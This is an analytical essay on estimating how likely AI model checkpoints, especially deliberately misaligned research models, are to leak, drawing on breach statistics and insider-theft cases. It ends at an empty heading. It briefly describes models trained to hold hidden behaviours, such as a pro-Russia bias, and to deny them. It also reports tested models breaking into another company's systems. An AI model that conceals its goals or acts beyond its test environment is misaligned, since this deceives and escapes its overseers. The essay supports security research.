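# Source-code leaks and data breaches as reference classes for the leakage of AI model checkpoints

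## What a checkpoint leak is and what a base rate requires

A checkpoint leak occurs when someone unauthorised obtains a copy of an AI model's saved weights, whether through theft, an insider's actions or a mistake. Such leaks particularly worry researchers who deliberately train models to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, because they would not want those models in circulation. Too few leaks of model weights are on record to show how often they happen, so people estimate the rate from statistics on data breaches, studies of employees who steal from their employers, or thefts of proprietary source code. Whether such an estimate is sound depends on exactly which events were counted and how many opportunities there were for them to occur.

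### Weights, checkpoints and models built to misbehave

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does what its developer wants. A large model has billions of them. A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, that stores the weights at one point in training. A developer may save many checkpoints in a single training run, and anyone who has one can run and modify the model as it stood at that point.

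RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why a thief would want the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights are the product of that spending, the training data and the developer's know-how. To use them, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that existed before training began. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer cannot take the copy back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) deals with models that developers publish deliberately, but its list of what a downloader can do out of the developer's sight (copy, modify, retrain, host, pass on) also applies to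 someone who stole the files.

A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would not want. A deliberately misaligned model, also called a model organism after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, is one that researchers have trained to have a harmful or deceptive tendency so that they can study it. They have reason to study it because, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the most worrying behaviour so far appears only in stress tests that researchers construct, and those researchers cannot fully explain why it emerges.

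Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a public model with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another is steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to the model. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on sample conversations that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models, again by two methods, not to admit to the behaviour when asked (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). Each round of training produced an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that changes how the large model behaves. Since the large model is public, someone stealing a model of this design would need to take only the adapter.

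The label on such a file is not always accurate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, did. A leaked checkpoint that its makers describe as deceptive could therefore be fairly harmless.

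The chance of a leak matters because the case for building these models depends on their staying inside the lab. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a short forum post, compares broadly similar research to experiments that give a virus new abilities, and asks what precautions it would need. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 post in which researchers at Anthropic proposed the work as a research programme, considers the objection that it creates models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. It replies that the models of the day were too weak to do serious harm, and that so long as nobody releases the misaligned ones publicly, the remaining danger is a model that manipulates its handlers or breaks out of its data centre. The claim about weakness is less convincing now that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, have reported that models under test at OpenAI broke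 into another company's systems in July 2026. The argument therefore depends more on nobody releasing the models, and a thief or a careless contractor could make them public without the lab choosing to. Without some estimate of how likely that is, neither side can judge how strong the reply is.

### Five ways for a copy to get out

An outsider may break into the developer's systems and copy the checkpoint files. An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner, may misuse their access to take them. Somebody may expose the files by accident, for instance by leaving a storage folder open to the internet. An authorised recipient, such as an outside research group, may pass on its copy. Someone may also break into a company that stores the files for the developer.

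An outsider who logs in with a stolen password is still an outsider, and an employee who copies the files for a bribe is an insider, whoever pays the bribe. A recipient who shares a checkpoint onward already has a copy, whereas an insider takes one from the developer's systems. Breach statistics and studies of insider theft each cover only some of the five routes, so a rate for one route cannot be used as the rate for all five.

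The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models and machine-learning tools, could easily be miscounted as a checkpoint leak because the company stores model files. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the break-in exposed internal datasets and user credentials, so on that account no checkpoint leak followed from it. The talk of OpenAI's models "escaping" refers to the models acting outside their test environment, not to a stranger acquiring their weights, so it doesn't describe a leak either.

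Deliberate publication is not a leak either. Sheshadri and colleagues publicly released the AuditBench models with their training data and code. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) has since followed the published recipe to rebuild models with four of the behaviours, so someone who wants such a model doesn't need to steal one. The leaks worth estimating are of checkpoints that a lab has withheld, especially where the underlying model or the training method is also secret.

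Whoever obtains a copy of a checkpoint may publish it or keep it private. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Only published copies can be counted reliably, because anyone can find them. An intelligence service that copies a checkpoint has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may never notice, so any tally of known leaks is a minimum.

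Publication and secret theft also differ in the harm they do. Publication makes the model permanently available to everyone, while secret theft gives it to one party, who may be more capable than most. Anyone estimating "the chance of a leak" should specify whether the estimate includes secret thefts.

### From a count to a probability

A base rate is the number of events in a set of past cases divided by the set's exposure, or the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. For checkpoints, a natural unit of exposure is the lab-year, meaning one organisation holding at least one relevant checkpoint for one year. A lab whose only deliberately misaligned models are already public contributes no lab-years, because those models can no longer leak.

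If eight labs each held such a checkpoint for five years, and two leaks occurred in those 40 lab-years, the base rate r would be 2/40, or 0.05 leaks per lab-year.

To turn this into the probability P that a given lab has at least one leak over t years, the formula is

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

Suppose the t years are divided into n equal slices, so short that no slice can contain two leaks. The chance of a leak in any slice is about rt/n, so the chance of no leak in all n slices is about (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), so P, the chance of at least one leak, is 1 − exp(−rt). With r = 0.05 and t = 5, exp(−0.25) is about 0.78, and P is about 22%. Many fields use this formula; *A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units* applies it to infections that pass between patients.

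Multiplying an annual rate of 5% by the number of years gives a close enough probability over five years (25%), but over twenty years it gives 100%, when the correct figure is 63%, and over thirty it gives 150%. Fleurence and Hollenbeak (2007), in *Rates and Probabilities in Economic Modelling*, a guide for health economists, noted that people still confused rates and probabilities despite earlier guidance. Readers make the reverse mistake when they take a probability for a period of several years and divide it by the number of years. The correct conversion is r = −ln(1 − P)/t. A 20% chance over two years corresponds to a rate of 0.112 a year, slightly more than the 0.10 that division gives.

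A larger mistake is to leave unclear whose leaks the estimate covers. At the invented rate of 0.05 leaks per lab-year, one lab has a 22% chance of at least one leak over five years. Ten labs over the same period have 50 lab-years of exposure, so rt is 2.5 and the chance that at least one of them has a leak is 92%. A lab deciding whether its own project is safe enough needs the 22% figure, but someone judging the whole research programme needs the 92% figure, since a single published copy is available to everybody.

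The formula holds only if the rate stays constant and one leak does not make the next more or less likely. It also takes r as given, but a count of two events is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The choice of unit also matters. A lab with fifty checkpoints in one storage system contributes the same exposure per year as a lab with a single checkpoint. That is reasonable if a thief who gets in takes everything at once, but if the main danger is onward sharing, each additional recipient is a new opportunity for a leak, and copies multiplied by years would be the better measure.

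### One lab, several reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a rate. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, saw that any single case belongs to many such classes and that the event has a different frequency in each. He also saw that the frequencies alone do not determine which class is the right one, which is known as the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem also arises for the other main interpretations of probability, so calling an estimate a personal judgement does not avoid it.

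A lab that trains AI models belongs to several reference classes: software companies, which lose source code; AI developers, which lose weights; and firms with trade secrets, which they lose to departing employees, among others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rates of loss in these three classes are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 a year. The same lab's chance of a loss within five years is then 39%, 22% or 5%, depending on which class the estimator puts it in.

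Argument can partly settle the choice of reference class. A later RAND study, on protecting a developer's algorithmic insights, found that insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across an organisation. The earlier study similarly noted that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, while the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. If these comparisons are right, a leak rate for trade secrets in general will tend to be too high for the weights of a large model. It may fit an adapter better, because adapters are much smaller.

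Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is hard to do for checkpoints, because the narrowest class, labs that hold unpublished and deliberately misaligned models, has almost no statistics, and the classes with good statistics are full of hospitals, retailers and banks. A broad class can also hide the difference that matters. If half the labs in a class leak at a rate of 0.09 a year and half at 0.01, the average rate of 0.05 implies a five-year chance of 22%, but the chance is 36% for the leakier labs and 5% for the careful ones. Forecasters dispute how far past cases can support a forecast about something new, but anyone who uses them has to choose a class and defend it.

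### Four tests for borrowed evidence

A reference class is defensible if it counts the same kind of event as a checkpoint leak, its denominator is known, few cases go unreported, and its rate is stable over time.

Stealing a customer list and stealing a checkpoint may both begin with the same stolen password, but the thief of a large checkpoint has to want it and has to move far more data. The rate of a different event can still be useful, but it needs a justifiable adjustment.

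Striking evidence most often fails to give a base rate because it lacks a denominator. Ten famous thefts give no rate until someone establishes how many organisations could have suffered one, and for how long. This is hard to establish for deliberately misaligned checkpoints, because any group with enough computing power can make its own from a published recipe, and nobody keeps a register of who has.

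Unreported cases make the true rate higher than the reported one, by an amount that is almost by definition hard to measure. In the invented example, if half of all leaks stay secret, the true rate is 0.10 and the five-year chance of a leak rises from 22% to 39%. If nine in ten stay secret, the rate is 0.5 and the chance is 92%. The correction also varies by route, and is larger for espionage, which mostly stays secret, than for onward sharing that ends in publication.

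Stability is the hardest of the four to check because we have to use past evidence to forecast the future. Attackers may grow more interested in weights as models become more valuable, and developers may tighten their controls in response. An average of past cases would reflect neither change. Methods of attack also change. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the July 2026 break-in "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). If he is right, earlier breach records contain no case in which the attacker was an AI model that another company was testing.

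## Breach databases and surveys

Breach databases record thousands of cases a year, but the intruders mostly take emails, plans and passwords. The headline figures also do not always make clear which organisations the compilers counted.

### How the Cyentia Institute reaches 9.3%

The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), or IRIS 2025, gives the most direct estimate of an organisation's yearly chance of an incident. Cyentia is a cyber-risk research firm, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsored the study. IRIS 2025 starts from Zywave's Cyber Loss Data, a commercial database of over 150,000 incidents collected from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. An incident is any event that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a firm's information, so defaced websites and system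 failures count as well as stolen customer files.

The researchers divided the years 2008 to 2024 into overlapping 12-month windows and counted each organisation's incidents in each window. They then fitted a random-effects model, which gives every industry or revenue band its own rate but treats those rates as draws from one common distribution. The estimate for a group with few records therefore moves towards the average. The fitted model gives the probability that an organisation has any given number of incidents in a year, but IRIS 2025 reports only the probability of at least one. A follow-up post, the Cyentia Institute's *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025), adds estimates of the probability of several incidents and argues that allowing for repeats is more realistic.

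For a typical firm, the yearly probability of at least one incident rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. Among the industries with published figures, manufacturing has the highest (11.2%) and entertainment the lowest (4.1%). The figure is 8.4% for the information sector, which includes software publishers and is where an AI developer would most obviously belong.

An appendix to the study compares firms of different sizes with the overall median. The last column below shows those ratios multiplied by 9.3%, assuming that the typical firm is the median firm.

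| Annual revenue | Relative to the median | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 0.60 | 5.6% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 0.67 | 6.2% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 0.80 | 7.4% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.20 | 11% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 2.49 | 23% |
| Over $100 billion | 3.46 | 32% |

These ratios need some care. A similar chart for industries puts the information sector at 1.55 times the median and manufacturing at only 1.03, which reverses their order in the yearly figures. The two charts may cover different periods, but multiplying 9.3% by 1.55 would give 14% for the information sector, which the same study elsewhere puts at 8.4%.

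Other evidence makes it plausible that larger firms face more attacks. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, a blog post from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, plots scores from the risk-modelling company CyberCube and finds that exposure to attack rises with revenue in every sector. Those scores come from models, not observed incidents, so they are weak confirmation. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of an AI lab's appeal to attackers, since a lab can have modest sales and very valuable weights.

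Recorded incidents have nearly quadrupled since 2008, which makes it hard to estimate a stable rate. Some of the rise is probably a change in what became public. Cyentia Institute researchers attribute the early part of the rise partly to new disclosure laws, and the later part to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The most recent counts are also incomplete, because incidents take time to reach the public record. When the researchers used the news-monitoring service Feedly to fill in the last quarter of 2024, an apparent fall in incidents disappeared.

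### Who is in the denominator

The 9.3% probability is the share of organisations in the incident database that have an incident in a year, not the share of all firms. The Cyentia Institute team divided by the number of organisations in the database because nobody knows how many exist worldwide. Every organisation in the database has had at least one publicly known incident at some time, so the calculation leaves out firms that have never had one, whether through good security or good luck.

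Earlier editions gave a lower estimate alongside this upper one. The 2025 edition keeps only the upper estimate, describing it as more conservative and better suited to managing risk, and argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already. This is a reasonable position for a company deciding how much insurance to buy, since guessing too high is the safer mistake, but it biases a base rate upwards.

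The size of the bias depends on how many firms are missing from the database. If one firm in ten appears in it, a rate of 9.3% among those firms is a rate of 0.93% among all firms, because the rest had no recorded incidents. The correction is probably small for the largest corporations, since few of them can have gone many years without a public incident, but it could be very large for small firms.

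The 8.4% rate is for organisations with at least one known incident. It is a fair estimate for Hugging Face, which now has a well-publicised break-in on record, but is likely to be too high for a university group that holds a few deliberately misaligned checkpoints and has never reported an incident.

### What "620 times" compares

IRIS 2025 also contains a much more dramatic figure, which it describes in two different ways. According to its key findings, the rate of incidents among the largest corporations, relative to population size, is 620 times higher (apparently than among smaller businesses). According to the body of the study, firms with revenue above $100 billion had "620 times more incidents than the number of megacorporations" in that group, which taken literally means 620 incidents per firm.

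The literal reading cannot be right. Zywave's sources added about 3,000 incidents a quarter in 2024, or 12,000 over the year. At 620 incidents each, about 19 firms would account for the whole year's total. The same chart gives a multiple of 0.53 for firms with revenue under $10 million. Taken literally, that would be about one incident a year for every two small firms, far above the 9.3% for a typical firm.

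The wording in the key findings is also wrong if it compares the largest firms with the smallest, because 620 divided by 0.53 is about 1,170. The figures fit an index that divides a group's share of all incidents by its share of all firms, so that an average firm scores 1. A footnote to the matching chart for industries describes its multiples in roughly this way. So the largest corporations appear in the record about 620 times as often, per firm, as the average firm, which is a very small business.

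This index uses Dun & Bradstreet's count of existing firms in each revenue band, whereas the ratios in the table above come from a model of firms in the incident database. The largest band's value is about 1,170 times the smallest band's on the index, but less than six times in the table (3.46 ÷ 0.60). Part of the difference is that a yearly probability counts a firm once, however many incidents it has. Small firms that never appear in the database explain at least some of the rest. The index can't be used to scale the 9.3% probability, because multiplying 9.3% by 620 would give well over 5,000%.

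### Verizon's shares of breaches

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the 19th in a yearly series by Verizon, an American telecommunications company. Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents from 145 countries, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, meaning confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers, law firms and police forces, supplied the records. The incidents took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, so the sample ends more than eight months before the Hugging Face break-in.

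Almost every figure in the report is a share of breaches. A third party, such as a supplier of software or services, was involved in 48% of breaches, and ransomware in 48%. Where the type of stolen data was known, intruders took internal material (mostly emails, plans and reports) in 67% of breaches, credentials such as passwords in 28%, and personal data in 23%.

These numbers describe recorded breaches, not the probability that an organisation will have one. Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, says that confusing the two is a common mistake. A case enters the sample only if an attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, and a contributor had a detailed enough record of it. The sample leaves out organisations that had no breach. A type of breach can therefore become a smaller share of the total even as the risk to each firm rises. For example,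 1,000 firms might have 10 breaches one year, five of them with ransomware, and 200 the next, 50 of them with ransomware. The ransomware share would halve, but each firm's chance of a ransomware breach would rise tenfold.

The shares also change sharply between editions. Third-party involvement doubled from 15% to 30% of breaches in the previous edition (Security Management, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025) and has now reached 48%. For a lab that keeps checkpoints with a cloud provider, this could mean that the danger from suppliers has tripled in two years. It could also mean that different contributors sent in different cases, or that investigators now look harder for a supplier's part in a breach. Verizon describes its data as a "sample of convenience" and acknowledges that very common types of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented because examples are so easy to get.

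The two big collections give different figures even for how intruders get in. Verizon reports that credential abuse was the initial way in for 13% of breaches. The Cyentia Institute reports that intruders used valid accounts in 46% of the 2024 incidents for which researchers could identify a method. Some of the gap must come from definitions, since Cyentia's percentages overlap and Verizon's category covers only the first step. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat any share of this kind as precise to within a few points.

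Verizon's "Secrets" category is the most relevant to checkpoints. It probably means trade secrets, because passwords have their own category. It is therefore broader than source code, and an analyst could easily have filed some stolen code under "Internal" instead. Secrets were taken in 13% of system intrusions, the largest group of breaches, in which outsiders use hacking and malicious software. Across industries, the share ranges from 6% in construction to 68% in utilities.

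That spread closely matches the spread in espionage. In all nine industries for which the executive summary lists a share for secrets, the figure is within seven percentage points of the share of breaches motivated by espionage, and in eight it is within three. In utilities, espionage was the motive in 71% of breaches and secrets were stolen in 68%. The corresponding figures are 33% and 30% in public administration, and 5% and 6% in construction. Either spies are the main thieves of secrets, or the people who code the records tend to mark secrets as stolen once they know a spy was involved. In both cases, the share for secrets measures how much a sector interests spies.

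The information sector has no listed share for secrets, but its espionage share of 16% suggests that secrets were taken in roughly 16% of its breaches. If the four data types listed for the sector are its most common, the true figure is at most 24%, the share for credentials, which rank fourth. By the same reasoning, secrets were taken in at most 1% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, because the least common type listed for them has a 1% share. Verizon attributes all breaches at these businesses to outsiders seeking money. This uniformity may reflect thin records from ransomware cases as much as a lack of interest in small firms' secrets.

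### A survey with a true sample

The UK government's survey avoids the selection problem in both databases because its interviewers choose organisations before knowing whether they have had a breach or attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), for which Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. Ipsos weighted the answers to match UK businesses by size, sector and region. The margin of error on figures for all businesses is at most 2.6 percentage points.

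Forty-three percent of these businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. In the information and communication sector, the share was 63%, more than seven times the IRIS probability for the information sector.

Most of the difference arises because the survey counts attacks as well as breaches. Phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or a payment, affected 38% of all businesses, and 51% of those with any breach or attack had experienced only phishing. A phishing email can count even if nobody falls for it. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. Such incidents seldom reach the newspapers or the courts, so few would enter Zywave's database, but people will mention them to an interviewer who promises anonymity.

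DSIT also estimates that 19% of businesses were victims of a cyber crime, a narrower category that excludes attacks stopped by software and accidental access by staff. Phishing still accounts for most of that figure, and only 3% of businesses had a cyber crime of any other kind, such as hacking or ransomware. Ransomware affected 1% of businesses but features in 48% of Verizon's breaches, so a share of breaches can be very different from a rate per organisation.

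The 3% comes closest of these figures to measuring serious intrusions. It is only a third of the IRIS estimate of 9.3%, even though the survey includes events that never became public. The gap arises because the survey's denominator is much larger. DSIT equates its 43% with about 612,000 businesses, which implies some 1.4 million in the UK alone. If the 12,000 incidents that Cyentia counted in 2024 each struck a different organisation, the 9.3% rate would imply about 130,000 organisations worldwide.

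The survey also suggests how much the public record leaves out. DSIT estimates that UK businesses suffered about 70,000 non-phishing cyber crimes in a year, nearly six times the number of incidents that Cyentia found worldwide. Most were minor, with a median cost of £250, so the comparison doesn't show how many serious thefts stay hidden.

A typical UK business is a poor model for an AI developer. Micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, make up 81% of the businesses the survey represents. Cyber crime affected 17% of them and 48% of large businesses. The sector figures are also volatile. The share of information and communication businesses that experienced a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in one year. DSIT suggests that defences may be improving, but chance could account for some of the fall because the sector is only part of a sample of 2,112.

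### Thefts that nobody has to disclose

A company whose customer records are stolen usually has to disclose the theft, because US state notification laws and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation apply to breaches of personal data. Source code and model weights are generally not personal data, so an intruder who copies only those files may not trigger these laws. Databases built from public disclosures will therefore contain many breaches of patient records and few thefts of designs. The Cyentia Institute acknowledges that its data underrepresents events that do not trigger mandatory disclosure or have no immediate visible effect.

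Companies also have reasons not to report attacks. According to the Office of Financial Research post, reporting can damage a firm's reputation and may reveal information that encourages further attacks. In the UK survey, only 40% of affected businesses reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the organisation. This shows that not reporting is common, but the figure can't be used to correct counts of code theft for underreporting, because so many of the breaches were phishing attempts that hardly needed reporting.

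US securities law could require a listed company to disclose a theft of model weights even if no personal data was taken. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, the company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor.

Securities filings would still miss many of the leaks that matter here. University groups and privately held companies without registered securities have no duty to report material incidents in such filings. A company that does have this duty judges for itself whether an incident is material, and its filing need not identify the files taken. The theft of a deliberately misaligned research checkpoint could be dangerous to the public without being important to shareholders, since the checkpoint may bring in no revenue.

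Other disclosure duties are even narrower. Since May 2025, Australia has required businesses above a certain turnover to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours, according to an official account in Verizon's report. This requirement would not cover the theft of a checkpoint if the thief demanded no payment.

Code also leaves companies without an intrusion. In monitoring data that Verizon analyses separately from its breach data, source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI services. When an employee sends code to a service the employer has not approved, another company receives a copy, but breach counts will normally not include the event.

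### From incidents to stolen secrets

Multiplying the yearly chance of an incident by the share of incidents in which secrets are taken gives a rough yearly rate for the theft of secrets. The Cyentia Institute puts the chance at 8.4% for the information sector. That figure covers incidents of every kind, but Verizon's shares of stolen data cover only confirmed breaches, so the calculation must also include the share of incidents that are breaches. In Verizon's sample, that share was 65% for the information sector (1,099 of 1,703 incidents).

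The share for secrets is the hardest input to choose. The published 13% describes system intrusions in all industries, and leaves out mistakes by staff and most misuse by insiders. If no other type of breach involved any secrets, the share among all breaches would be about 8%, because system intrusions make up 61% of the total. The espionage figures point to about 16% for the information sector. Taking 13% as a middle value:

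8.4% × 65% × 13% ≈ 0.7% a year

Over five years that is a chance of about 3.5%. The table below changes one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Yearly chance | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Incident probability of 32%, for revenue above $100 billion | 2.7% | 13% |
| Incident probability of 0.84%, if one firm in ten is in the database | 0.07% | 0.35% |
| Every incident counts as a breach | 1.1% | 5.3% |
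| Secrets share of 8%, the minimum across all breaches | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Secrets share of 24%, the maximum for the information sector | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Secrets share of 1%, the maximum for small businesses | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Nine in ten thefts of secrets stay out of the record | 7% | 30% |

The middle factor has little effect, since treating every incident as a breach raises the estimate by only about half. Uncertainty about the denominator could lower the estimate by a factor of ten, and hidden thefts could raise it by the same factor. The estimate ranges from about 0.005% a year, using the smallest incident probability and the smallest secrets share, to about 12%, using the information sector's largest plausible secrets share and assuming nine hidden thefts for every known one.

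The multiplication also assumes that the two databases describe the same kinds of organisation and event, which is not quite true. Cyentia Institute researchers counted only public incidents, while some of Verizon's contributors supplied confidential cases, which are more likely to include thefts of secrets. Applying Verizon's share to Cyentia's incidents may therefore count some breaches of personal data as thefts of secrets, and still miss the thefts that never became public. The product also ignores repeat incidents. This makes little difference at 8.4%, but it understates the risk for the largest corporations, which may have several incidents in a year.

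Even with perfect inputs, the 0.7% would be the chance that someone steals a secret of any kind from a firm, whether a pricing plan or a model. An intruder may get a pricing plan by copying whatever is on one employee's laptop, where a large checkpoint is seldom kept.

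## Studies of insider theft

An employee who trains or tests a model usually has permission to open its checkpoint, so stealing it may not require a break-in. Researchers have studied this kind of theft through court files, incident databases, surveys and records of convicted spies. Nearly all of these studies count thieves, but few also count the honest people who had the same access, which is necessary to estimate how likely any one person is to steal.

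### Court files at Carnegie Mellon

CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has one of the best-known collections of insider cases. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) explains how CERT built it. Its researchers searched legal and news databases for crimes by employees, contractors and business partners in the United States. They kept a case if a US court had ruled on it or accepted a plea, and if the records were good enough to show what had happened. This gave them hundreds of cases over about a decade, 93 of them thefts of intellectual property. CERT uses that term for any information an organisation owns and wants to keep secret, so a checkpoint would qualify.

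Moore and colleagues studied how long before leaving a job thieves make their last copy. If the gap is usually short, a company can focus its reviews on people who are about to leave. An earlier analysis of 48 cases found that more than half of the thieves took something within 30 days of their departure. For the new analysis, the researchers needed cases with exact dates in which the theft came first, then the departure, then the discovery, and only 26 of the 93 qualified. Another 22 had the right sequence but lacked usable dates, and the other 45 had a different sequence or no record of one.

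To these 26 cases the researchers fitted a geometric distribution. Counting back from the day of departure, it gives each day the same small chance p of being the day of the last theft, provided that no later day was. The best fit was p = 0.02049, which puts the average gap at about 49 days. The chance that the last theft falls within the final n days is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 60 days this comes to 71%, close to the 70% that the researchers obtained by simulating 1,000 data sets from the same curve.

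The 70% is a prediction from a curve that fits the cases poorly, though the study's conclusion presents it as a fact about what thieves did. A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.017, so a mismatch this large would be unusual if the curve were right. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and call their results preliminary. The 26 cases also include only thieves who left the company before anyone noticed the theft, so the figure can't show how much theft is committed by people who stay in their jobs, or how many departing employees steal nothing.

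The files are more informative about who steals and what they take. Moore and colleagues report that scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople stand out among the thieves. A chapter of CERT's guide to insider crime, published on InformIT, adds that they take the information they use in their normal work. For a checkpoint, this points to the researchers who train and evaluate the model. It doesn't show that researchers are more dishonest than accountants, since accountants seldom have access to checkpoints.

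None of this gives a rate of theft. Suppose the 93 thefts all took place within ten years. If one million Americans had access to secrets worth stealing throughout that time, the rate was about one theft per 108,000 person-years of access (people multiplied by years). If 100 million had such access, it was about one per 10.8 million. The case files are compatible with both rates, and they leave out every theft that never reached a court. Moore and colleagues note that companies often fail to detect these thefts and struggle to identify who committed the ones they do detect.

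### Recent cases at AI and chip companies

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the most fully documented recent one because a jury heard the evidence. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. The stolen trade secrets described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen material.

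The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (order quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The seven trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding received a sentence of 12 months less a day (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

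A count of economic espionage cases would have included Ding's in the spring of 2026 and dropped it by the autumn, although the facts of the copying had not changed. Court records also accumulate slowly. Almost four years passed between Ding's first copying and the verdict, so a collection like CERT's can contain few of the thefts that AI companies have suffered since 2024.

Xuechen Li's case is newer and rests on allegations. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which Elon Musk's AI company filed in August of that year, describes Li as one of its first 20 or so engineers, with access to every part of its technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, and that he resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. It also says that he admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present. xAI lists model weights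 among its trade secrets, but without alleging there that Li took them. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, makes the more specific claim that he uploaded the company's entire source code. The firm's summary of xAI's later case against OpenAI, *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, likewise lists the source code and architecture of xAI's Grok model among the disputed secrets.

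In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed that later case for good. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, she held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation during his recruitment. When she dismissed an earlier version in February, she said xAI had merely pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). These rulings were about OpenAI's conduct, and a copy can be a leak even if no competitor ever uses it.

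Two disputes from 2026 concern hardware. In July Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees, alleging that one of them, Chang Liu, kept downloading designs and test procedures from Apple's servers after he had moved to OpenAI, with help from a colleague still at Apple (The Straits Times, *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*). OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. It has since accused one of its own former workers of taking more than 100 files about unreleased devices to Apple, which says it has found no evidence of this (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*). The descriptions of both disputes mention designs and manufacturing details, but not model weights.

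The insiders in these four cases were alleged or proven to have taken documents, code and designs. This fits RAND's argument that weights are harder to carry away, but supports it only weakly, because far more employees handle documents than weights and prosecutors can only charge thefts that somebody noticed. Insiders can leak weights, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did with a Mistral model in January 2024.

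The timing in two of the cases partly agrees with CERT's findings. Li's alleged copying took place a week before his last day at xAI. Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, but he had started copying them about 19 months earlier. A review of his last 60 days might have caught him without preventing the first leak. Moore and colleagues assume that most of the harm comes after the thief leaves, which is reasonable for a sales plan that a competitor will use but less so for a checkpoint, which a thief can publish the day he copies it.

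### The insider share of breaches

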